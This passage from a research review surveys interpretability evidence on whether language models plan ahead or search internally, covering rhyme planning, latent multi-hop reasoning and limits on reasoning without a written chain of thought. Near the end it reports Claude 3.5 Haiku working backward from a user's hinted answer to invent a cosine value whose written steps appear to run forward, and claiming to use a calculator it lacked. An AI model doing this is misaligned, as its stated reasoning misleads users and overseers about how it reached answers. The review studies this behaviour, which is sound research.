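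Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's activations at the last token into the first, in all layers at once. If those activations stored the choice of animal, the model should now write the second animal. Every model they tested wrote the second animal in less than 10% of cases and kept the original in more than 70%.

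This is strong evidence against a plan at the last token of the prompt, where the probe had found the information. It doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, because the model could still read every earlier position of the original prompt. Hanna and Ameisen also acknowledge that the swap worked better on Llama-3 8B than on other models, and that several representations might have to change together.

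A second argument doesn't depend on where a plan might be. In one story about polishing a car, the model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many other animals could be small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't prepare for it. Even if the model had represented the fox in advance, there would be no sign of backward planning.

### Traces of continuations the model did not choose

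None of these experiments tests whether a model represents a continuation that it then rejects, as it would have to if it searched. *Internal Planning in Language Models* does examine unused continuations, but only on the route-finding task. Each graph contained two correct routes and a decoy, an incorrect route that shared no nodes with them. For the cases that a model had solved, the researchers compared how much information its activations for the prompt had about the correct route it did not write with how much they had about the decoy.

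The models had more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy, but the difference was smaller on harder problems. For models trained to predict the next token, the ratio was 7.6 on routes of four nodes and 1.45 on routes of six. These models solved 92% of the four-node problems and 60% of the six-node ones. Models trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once had a ratio of 1.82 on the six-node problems and solved 85% of them.

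The trace may be a sign of search, but a network could also produce it in another way. It could mark every node between the start and the goal, which would include both correct routes, and then write whichever route was more strongly active. The two routes are equally good, so choosing between them requires no evaluation.

The decoy would be more informative, since a searching network might well consider it and reject it. But the study uses the decoy only as a baseline, so readers can't tell from the ratio whether the models considered it. The researchers also didn't alter the activations to see whether a model would switch routes, so the trace of the second route may not influence the choice.

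## How language models prepare a rhyme

A rhyming couplet sets a goal that ordinary prose lacks. The first line determines the sound that must end the second line, several words before the model writes that ending. The words in between can vary, but they have to lead to an ending that makes sense. Researchers can therefore check whether a model represents the ending early, and whether that representation affects the words before it.

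### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku came to end its line about the carrot with "rabbit" by working backwards from that word. They drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram showing which features raise the activation of which others. In this graph, features at the end of "grab it" activate features for words that rhyme with that phrase. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline, before the second line begins. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate others that make "rabbit" the likely next word.

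The graph describes a substitute network that the researchers built from features, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. They tested it by changing activations in Claude. Suppressing the features for the planned words or the rhyme at the newline, or injecting others there, strongly changed the probabilities for the last word. In one intervention, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" from another poem. They repeated this at different tokens, and it changed the last word only at the newline.

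The model also plans backward, so the planned word affects the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features increase the activity of features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. The new ending didn't need one, because hunger can literally be a habit.

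Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", but both lines lead naturally to their endings. In another success they list, injecting "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

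The 70% measures how well an injected plan works, not how often the model makes one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their features did not include the other planned words, or the model does not always plan. They chose to present cases in which their method had worked, which they call a biased sample. These cases show that the mechanism exists in this model, but not that it is common. Since Claude's weights and the features are proprietary, outside researchers have had to look for the same mechanism in open models.

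### Where open models keep the rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", with 105 first lines for each. They steered the models from one rhyme family towards another using the mean difference in activations between the two, applied at a single token near the end of the first line. Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

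With steering, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without it. The exceptions were two small models that rhymed poorly even without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

How strongly the steering results suggest planning depends on where the steering was applied. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, whereas steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The last word sets the rhyme, so any model that rhymes must use its sound at some point. Steering "wing" towards "-ight" changes the stored sound of the first line, much as replacing "wing" with "height" in the prompt would. A model that selected the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would also end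 on "light". The stored sound can be mistaken for a plan because it predicts and affects the coming rhyme, although the model has not yet selected a word.

The larger Qwen-3 models seem to retrieve the rhyme sound only when the second line is nearing its end, although the sound is available throughout. Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen-3 14B continued "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model writes the beginning of the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that respond when a line of poetry is nearly over become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the position. Attention then brings the "-ayed" sound into the second line, which raises the probability of "laid".

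Something similar may happen when Gemma-2-2B ends the carrot couplet with "a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues inspected the features behind the last word and found one group for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". "Habit" has the right sound and names a compulsion, so the two groups together point to it at the end of the line.

Testing a position after the word that supplies the sound helps distinguish a plan from a stored sound. Ma and Rui tested the newline, about eight tokens before the rhyme. At least in the largest models, their probes predicted the rhyme much better there than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. From probes alone, one might conclude that large models generally plan at the newline.

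Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui copied activations between first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear", then counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the line the activations came from. The table shows the percentages when they replaced the activations in all layers at one position. Each percentage is based on 100 lines.

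| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the rhyme at the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect at the newline rose to a peak of 63% in layer 33. They used only five pairs of prompts, and the effect at that layer ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs.

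They traced this transfer to five attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. These heads copy information from the last word to the newline. Changing only that information redirected 57% of the lines, about 90% of the peak effect, while changing randomly chosen heads redirected none.

This does not show that Gemma-3-27B has picked a word by the newline. The heads may carry only the sound, because the patches swapped one rhyme for another, not two words with the same sound. The model also does not need the newline. When Maar and colleagues stopped it from attending to the newline, it could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme, presumably by attending to the last word directly. It did badly only when they blocked both the newline and the last word. The Claude experiment is stronger evidence that a model picks a specific word, because "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme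 with "grab it", so the sound cannot explain why suppressing one brings out the other.

Attempts to repeat Anthropic's test of different positions show that the last position before the output is easily mistaken for a planning site. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) initially reported that the result replicated on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A July 2026 correction notes that the effective position in these models was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word, not the newline.

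A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), studied four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's feature directly before the rhyme raised that word's probability from almost zero to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. The same injection at the newline had no effect. Random features also had their greatest effect at the last position, though it was far weaker. An effect at a single position may therefore only show where the output is easiest to change.

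These prompts ended just before the rhyme, so Jacopin also steered at the newline and let the models write the entire line. The injected word became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, while the rhyme at the end did not change. The steering affected the output, but the models wrote the word immediately instead of building the line towards it. Replacing all the activations at the newline with those from a poem with a different rhyme produced the other rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

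Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". The search was for features that directly promote rhyme words, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form. Replacing all the activations avoids that problem, so the result of doing so is better evidence that these small models keep no rhyme plan at the newline.

Size probably matters, but it does not fully explain which models use the newline to prepare a rhyme. Gemma 2 9B does, while the much larger Llama-3 70B does not. Tokenization does not explain the difference either. Qwen and Llama treat the comma and newline as one token and Gemma treats them as two, but Gemma-3 12B showed no effect at the newline, unlike the 27B model, which also treats them as two. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is architecture or training.

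### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

The dispute over backward planning is about whether the words before the rhyme make it easier to reach.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the wording of a second line favours its rhyme sound. One model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". The model then had no first line to rhyme with, so if it still produced "-ick" words more often than chance, the wording must favour that sound. They estimated chance from how often the model produced words from the other rhyme families.

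All 23 models did better than chance. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhymes. For instance, a model steered towards "-ain" continued the brick couplet with "enduring sun and rain". The words "sun and" make "rain" likely even for a reader who hasn't seen the first line.

In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carry much of this influence. At every token of the second line, they attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, Maar and colleagues replaced only these heads' outputs with their outputs under steering. This reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering's effect on which continuation the model was more likely to produce.

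Hanna and Ameisen came to a more negative conclusion about Qwen-3. At the end of a couplet's first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted the features for another couplet's rhyme. The larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then often wrote the new rhyme, with accuracy reaching about 40%, compared with 60% for ordinary rhyming. The words before the rhyme also changed, but that alone doesn't show that they led up to it.

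Hanna and Ameisen took two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written while they steered the model towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word from each. They put each version back after the first line and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. If the steered wording had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from the steered version than from the normal one. It did about equally well from both. Results for the larger models leaned slightly towards backward planning, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that there is no strong sign of it.

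The difference between the models can't fully explain the disagreement, because Maar and colleagues also included Qwen3. The tests also differ. When the first line is removed, the model has only the wording to go on, so even a slight bias towards the rhyme will show. When the first line is present and steering is on, the model can retrieve the rhyme whatever the wording is. As a made-up example, the words "sun and" might raise the chance of an "-ain" word from 5% to 20% when nothing else points to it, but make no visible difference when the rhyme sound already strongly favours "rain". Both findings can therefore be true, because the wording can favour the rhyme without the model needing it to produce the rhyme.

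The interventions also differed. Maar and colleagues added the whole average difference between two rhyme families, while Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features identified as rhyme features by a rule that they say misses some. Hanna and Ameisen's steering may therefore have been too incomplete to change the rest of the line. However, an average difference can contain more than sound. If many lines ending in "-ight" are about darkness, steering towards "-ight" may also introduce words about darkness, which would make "night" likely without any plan for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues replaced some of their training lines to balance the final words, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

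Hanna and Ameisen did find preparation over shorter distances. In a few couplets by Qwen-3 14B, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", though such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. When they injected such features into models continuing simple children's stories, larger models more often adapted the text to the injected word, with phrases such as "had a recurring dream". The effect depended on the strength of the injection. These models seem able to prepare a phrase, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku restructured a line.

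The way models learn may partly explain why this ability develops slowly. During ordinary training, a model predicts the next token of a text that someone else wrote. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake does not make the noun harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that there may be more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

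### Articles, verbs and code

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a simpler test of backward planning because the model has only one word to prepare, and grammar determines which word is correct. Hanna and Ameisen found that all the Qwen-3 models usually wrote "a" where it was correct on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen-3 14B also wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, while the two smallest models never did.

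The models in between, Qwen-3 4B and 8B, had the beginnings of the same mechanism. When they failed to write "an" where it was correct, fewer features for the coming noun were active than when they succeeded. Multiplying the activations of these features by five made "an" much more likely in those cases, but had almost no effect where "a" was correct. The models seem to write "a" by default and to need a representation of the noun only to write "an".

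"Accountant" raises the probability of "an" mostly through other features, including ones that promote a particular article. Hanna and Ameisen showed this by repeating the intervention while holding all the other features fixed, which left only the direct link that a model might learn because the two words often occur together. The effect became much weaker. To address the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, they also used prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to write "is" before "1". A model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a unit. Models smaller than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

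Maar and colleagues found that steering at the question mark shifted the choice of article in all 23 of their models. For example, steering from questions answered by "elephant" towards questions answered by "whale" made "an" rarer. This is weaker evidence that the noun determines the article, because the steering direction contains everything that differs on average between the two kinds of question, and so may carry information about the article as well as the noun. Their prompts also began with two sample answers, one with "a" and one with "an", which may have helped the smaller models.

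Writing code requires a model to prepare further ahead. Nainani and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python tasks it could solve. By their criteria, the model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11, and they did not classify the other 36 as either. One task was to sort pairs of values by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the sorting instruction ends in the number 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and it never wrote the instruction that would have contained the "1".

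Another example from Nainani and colleagues is less convincing. To compute the *n*-th tetrahedral number, the model wrote the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. They trace a plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the task description. That word appears to come before the text that specifies what to find, and attention can't draw on later positions, so a feature there could hardly hold a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature made the model write a different, incorrect program, but the suppression may have disturbed something more general than a plan.

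They also tested the base version of the model, before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. On the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign, which belongs to a wrong formula. The researchers describe these as competing plans. The model wrote the wrong formula, but when they suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one.

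### Whether two active candidates amount to search

At the newline, "rabbit" and "habit" seem to be alternatives, like the "2" and the minus sign in the code, so there is a reasonable case for calling the process a search. The model has two possible endings for a line that must rhyme and make sense, and it ends up with one of them. It can also use the other, since it builds a line that ends on "habit" when researchers suppress "rabbit". Both candidates are present before the model writes any of the line, so choosing between them could determine all of it.

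However, the evidence so far does not show how the model chooses the word. It could choose "rabbit" simply because the carrot in the first line activates that word more strongly than the alternatives, much as an image classifier picks a label without searching. Suppressing a classifier's strongest label would also make it output the next strongest.

Even the assumption that both words are candidates for the ending needs support. Hanna and Ameisen note that the features they call planning features represent a word in general, not just a word that the model plans to write. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues used likewise responds to the word in many contexts. A feature for "habit" might therefore be active at the newline only because the word resembles "grab it". The suppression experiment shows that "habit" can become the ending when "rabbit" is suppressed, but not that it was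 a candidate before then.

The injections are also weak evidence against search. With "green" injected after the line about the moon's gentle light, Claude wrote towards it although it doesn't rhyme. If the model checked each candidate against the rhyme at that point, one might expect it to reject "green" and fall back on "night". The injection may have been strong enough to override such a check, or it may have taken effect after it. But the result fits a simpler process in which the most active word shapes the line and is not evaluated again.

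*Internal Planning in Language Models* counts a planner as "branch-aware" if it keeps several plausible futures available and compares them before committing to one. The rhyme experiments provide some evidence that several futures are available, but none that the model compares them. They have not shown that Claude works out a line ending in "rabbit" and a line ending in "habit", rates both, and chooses on that basis. A search would not have to compose both lines word for word. A rough estimate of how well each would turn out could be enough, as long as it depended on what choosing each ending would lead to.

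The mechanisms also seem to be task-specific, whereas a general search procedure should serve different goals. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen also think that models acquire planning abilities piecemeal. This is stronger evidence against a general planner than against search, since a model could have a separate search for each task.

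An experiment could settle this by making it harder to write a good line to one ending without changing the endings themselves. For example, the prompt could forbid the word "like" in the second line, which makes it harder to finish with "like a starving rabbit" but no harder to finish with "a powerful habit". If the model favors "rabbit" only because of its association with carrots, "rabbit" should still be the stronger candidate at the newline, and the model should have difficulty later in the line. If the model evaluates how well it can reach each ending, "habit" should be the stronger candidate before the model writes the first word. In that case, forbidding "powerful" should shift the preference toward "rabbit", and forbidding an irrelevant word should have no effect.

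The model might reach "rabbit" another way, so the researchers would have to measure how good the lines are. They could inject each ending under each rule, sample many lines and have readers rate them. The relative strength of the two candidates at the newline should then follow the ratings, even for combinations of rules that the model is unlikely to have been trained on.

Even this result could have a simpler cause. Forbidding "like" might weaken the features for comparisons, which might be linked to "rabbit" without the model evaluating any line. To rule this out, researchers would train a probe to read from the activations at the newline how well the model expects the line to turn out with each ending, especially the one it will reject. They would then change only that estimate, leaving the rule, the comparison features and the features for both words untouched. If the model switches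 endings only when the estimate for the rejected ending is raised above that for the chosen one, it is comparing the consequences of its alternatives. Researchers could start with Gemma-3-27B, because its weights are public and its newline affects the rhyme, but they would first have to show that it represents particular words at the newline and not just a sound.

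## Two-step questions answered without written reasoning

Researchers can follow a model's internal steps more closely on factual questions than on rhymes, because they know in advance what each step should be. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can work out that the state is Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so if the model represents it and uses it to find "Austin", the model has taken a step of reasoning without writing it down.

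### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and drew an attribution graph for its answer, "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together promote "Austin".

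The researchers then tested this account on Claude itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "Austin" but left the capital-naming features mostly unchanged, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened the capital-naming features and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they inhibited the capital-naming features directly, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

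The researchers then replaced the middle step. The same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas activates features for California, and the model answers "Sacramento". In the Dallas sentence, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features instead. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still named Dallas. They also tried places that are not US states, some of which needed stronger activation to change the answer.

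Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model uses a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", as one would expect if the two cities often appeared together in the training data. So a correct answer alone does not show which path produced it. The swap shows that the path through the state is strong enough to override the shortcut, at least in this example.

### Shortcuts and late second steps

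Earlier researchers had also looked for such chains, as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues did in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). Multi-hop reasoning links several facts to reach an answer, and a model does it latently when it doesn't write out the steps. Lindsey and colleagues summarize the earlier evidence as showing real multi-hop reasoning to varying degrees in different contexts.

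*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) suggests that models sometimes fail because they may identify the middle entity, such as Texas, so deep in the network that too few layers remain to look up the next fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) recounts that models answered more of these questions when researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones. This result fits the explanation, because the copying gives the model more layers for the second step.

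Liu and colleagues tested questions that link up to four facts. Even when Llama 3 8B had learned every fact a question required, it often failed to combine them. It correctly answered 59% of such questions when they linked two facts and 41% when they linked three or four. The older GPT-J-6B scored 44% with two facts and 19% with four.

The researchers also examined the order in which the steps appear by copying activations from each layer into a placeholder in another prompt and checking which entities the model then named. With two facts, the middle entity became readable before the answer, as expected if the model looks up the facts one after another, but with four facts the order could reverse. In Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average, before the first middle entity became readable at the question's subject, at layer 5.6 on average.

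Their explanation is that early layers recall many associated facts at once, and later attention layers pick out the relevant ones. An answer recalled early can influence the final choice. Another possibility is that the middle entity was present earlier in a form this method could not read. Either way, a model may answer a longer question correctly without working through it one fact at a time.

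Shortcuts make correct answers harder to interpret. To answer which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model can recall that she was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the Games that year. But it could also reach the correct answer, the United States, by associating an American actress with her own country. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed shortcuts between the first and last entities.

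One way to rule out memorised answers is to use invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts, then asked questions that combined two of them. The models failed, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. As a made-up example, a model might learn that a fictional person called Kevin was born in Dallas, then correctly name the state he was born in. No earlier text links Kevin to Texas, so the model has to combine the new fact with one it already knew. This is strong evidence that models can combine facts without written reasoning, but the failures with two invented facts show that they can't do it with just any facts they have learned.

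### How many steps fit into one forward pass

A model that writes out its reasoning (a *chain of thought*) can put an intermediate result into the text and use it when the network runs again. Without writing, it has to fit all the steps into a fixed number of layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without interpretable intermediate steps, and calculate upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. These bounds apply to what the architecture allows, and a trained model may have learned to do much less.

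Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested trained models on star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead away from a start node. For example, the branches might be 1 → 5 → 8 → 2, 1 → 9 → 4 → 7 and 1 → 3 → 6 → 10, with 7 as the target. The model receives the connections, the start and the target, and must name the first node on the correct branch, which is 9. All three branches look alike near the start, so the model has to trace the connections to do better than guessing. The test graphs were new, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

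The researchers trained each network on graphs of a single depth and rewarded only the final answer. They could not train OpenAI's GPT-5.4 further, so they tested it with and without a few solved examples in the prompt. They also set its reasoning effort to "none", so it had to answer without a hidden chain of thought.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
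| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | A few examples | 7 |

To be credited with a given number of steps, a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so GPT-5.4's seven steps don't mean that it reliably solves graphs of that depth. They also aren't directly comparable to linking seven facts about the world, because the prompt contains every connection in the graph, whereas a model has to recall facts from its weights, such as that Dallas is in Texas.

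Models seem to be limited mostly by their ability to discover the method. No model learned anything useful when trained directly on graphs six, seven or eight steps deep, but some models trained on shallower graphs could solve graphs up to eight steps deep. Models that wrote out the steps learned to solve graphs 20 steps deep after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also note that small networks trained by Saparov and colleagues on a mixture of shallow and deep graphs handled at least 15 steps in one forward pass. A different training method could therefore considerably increase the number of steps models can handle without writing them out.

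To see how the small transformer solved the task, Xu and colleagues measured how much of its attention went to connections on the correct branch. With three or more branches, successful networks concentrated their attention on that branch and followed it from the target back to the start, while unsuccessful ones spread their attention evenly. As in the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, working backwards doesn't require comparing branches.

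With two branches, even the successful network spread its attention about evenly. The researchers suggest that it may follow one branch at random and choose the other if the first does not reach the target. That would be close to search, because the network would reject a branch based on where it led. But a network that traced both branches without using the result of the wrong one would show much the same attention pattern, so the pattern alone cannot establish that the network is rejecting branches this way.

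### The global workspace experiments

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain has many specialised processes and a shared workspace whose contents they can all use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents evidence that language models have something similar. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

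The researchers looked for this workspace with a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words. They measured how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ and position t affects the activations in the last layer, both at t and at later positions t′. Averaged over positions and 1,000 texts, this gives a table of numbers for each layer:

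J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J<sub>ℓ</sub> by a set of activations h<sub>ℓ</sub> estimates what they typically contribute to the last layer. The model's own output weights W<sub>U</sub> then turn this estimate into a score for every token:

softmax(W<sub>U</sub> norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub>))

Here, norm rescales the numbers as the model normally does before producing its output. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activations tend to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many texts picks out representations that the model could put into words in many different contexts.

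On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this step, the researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated this experiment on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing each middle step with a random alternative of the same kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

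The model seems to use the middle step before it has computed the answer, because swapping the middle steps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the direction for "spider" contained some information about "8", and swapping in "ant" therefore changed the answer directly, without a second lookup, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also built a representation of each middle step without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then split the result into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder succeeded on 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original values. Most of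 what the activations contain about the middle step therefore seems to have little effect on the answer.

The results of each step in a longer calculation can also appear in order. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. With layers numbered from 0 (first) to 100 (last), 21 becomes the top word in the lens at around layer 71, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 reaches the top only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model uses these values at the depths where they appear in the lens.

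Another experiment tested how much the model depends on such representations in general. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this removal reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging a text's sentiment. On school maths problems, the removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think this is because the model does not have to hold the steps internally if it writes them down.

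The paper also reports evidence of planning in a rhyming couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Both endings rhyme with "night", so a stored rhyme sound can't explain the change. The model represents a particular word in advance and picks the word before it to fit, which is backward planning. However, this is a single couplet, and only one word before the ending changed.

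### Why a chain of facts is not a search

In a chain of facts, each step follows from the last. If state(x) is the state that contains x, and capital(x) is the capital of x, then

capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin

Each lookup has one correct result, so the network does not need to list options or rate them. The word "capital" determines which fact to retrieve, but it does not provide a way to compare Austin with Sacramento.

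The model switches to "Sacramento" after the researchers replace Texas with California. This resembles passing a revaluation test, but a printed table of state capitals would also give a different answer for a different state.

The network could select an answer from several alternatives just by adding up associations. When the researchers inhibited "Dallas", the model named other capitals, so the capital-naming features probably promote many capitals at once. Liu and colleagues likewise describe a broad recall of facts followed by a selection. "Austin" receives support from both "capital" and "Texas", while "Sacramento" receives support only from "capital", so the network can select "Austin" without working out anything further about either city.

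A better test would use a question that requires a comparison, such as which of the states bordering Texas has the most populous capital. A model could answer by finding Santa Fe, Oklahoma City, Little Rock and Baton Rouge and comparing their populations. Researchers could then raise only the population the model represents for Baton Rouge. If the model's answer changed from Oklahoma to Louisiana exactly when that number passed the one for Oklahoma City, the model would be evaluating an alternative it normally rejects, which would be a search over facts but not over courses of action.

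*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a choice between two actions. The prompt contains a history of choices between A and B, ending with A, and a statement that the last outcome made the model either happy or sad. The model must then either repeat its last choice or switch. The lens shows words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome, and the model picks A, while after a sad one it shows words such as "switch", and the model picks B. Swapping these representations flips the choice in both directions.

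Although the prompt mentions both strategies, only the one that fits the outcome appears strongly in the lens, so the representation seems to record a choice the model has already made. The model could make that choice with a simple rule, such as repeating whatever led to a happy outcome, without estimating the results of A and B. However, the lens can only show concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it could miss a comparison that the model represents in another way.

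The Dallas experiment does not show planning either. The prompt ends in "is", so "Austin" is the next token, which Hanna and Ameisen consider too close to count as forward planning. In their example, where the model has read only "The capital of Texas", an early representation of "Austin" would count as backward planning only if it helped cause the model to produce "is". Researchers could test this by suppressing that representation at that point and checking whether "is" becomes less likely.

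### Working backwards from a hinted answer

In another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to reasoning from a goal. The user asked it to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model cannot compute this cosine directly. It wrote out its reasoning and gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

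According to the attribution graph, Claude took the 4 from the hint, divided it by the 5 that it was about to multiply by, and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. It did the division without writing it down, so the written steps appear to run forwards from the cosine to the answer. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, Claude's steps consistently led to the new suggested answer.

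Claude did not do this when it could solve the problem. When the researchers gave it a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. When they asked for the cosine without a hint, it claimed to use a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so Claude was probably guessing, although the method could have missed one.

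The hinted case fits the idea of backward planning well. A representation of the target determines an earlier value that leads to it, and changing the target immediately changes that value. In the Dallas question, by contrast, the model starts from the information it has and has no target answer to work back from.

Still, there is no sign that Claude compares options. Dividing 4 by 5 gives only one result, so this is another lookup or calculation, in the opposite direction. To find 0.8 by search, Claude would have to consider values such as 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, multiply each by 5, and reject those that don't give 4. A problem that is harder to invert would be more informative. For instance, if a model had to find a number x for which x³ + x is 30, it might try 2, get 10, and move on to 3. Researchers could look for the 10 in its activations and test whether changing it affects the model's choice.

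It is also unclear why Claude treats the hinted answer as a goal. An attribution graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why the model attends to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues speculate that features related to using hints, or to telling users what they want to hear, may be involved.

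## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

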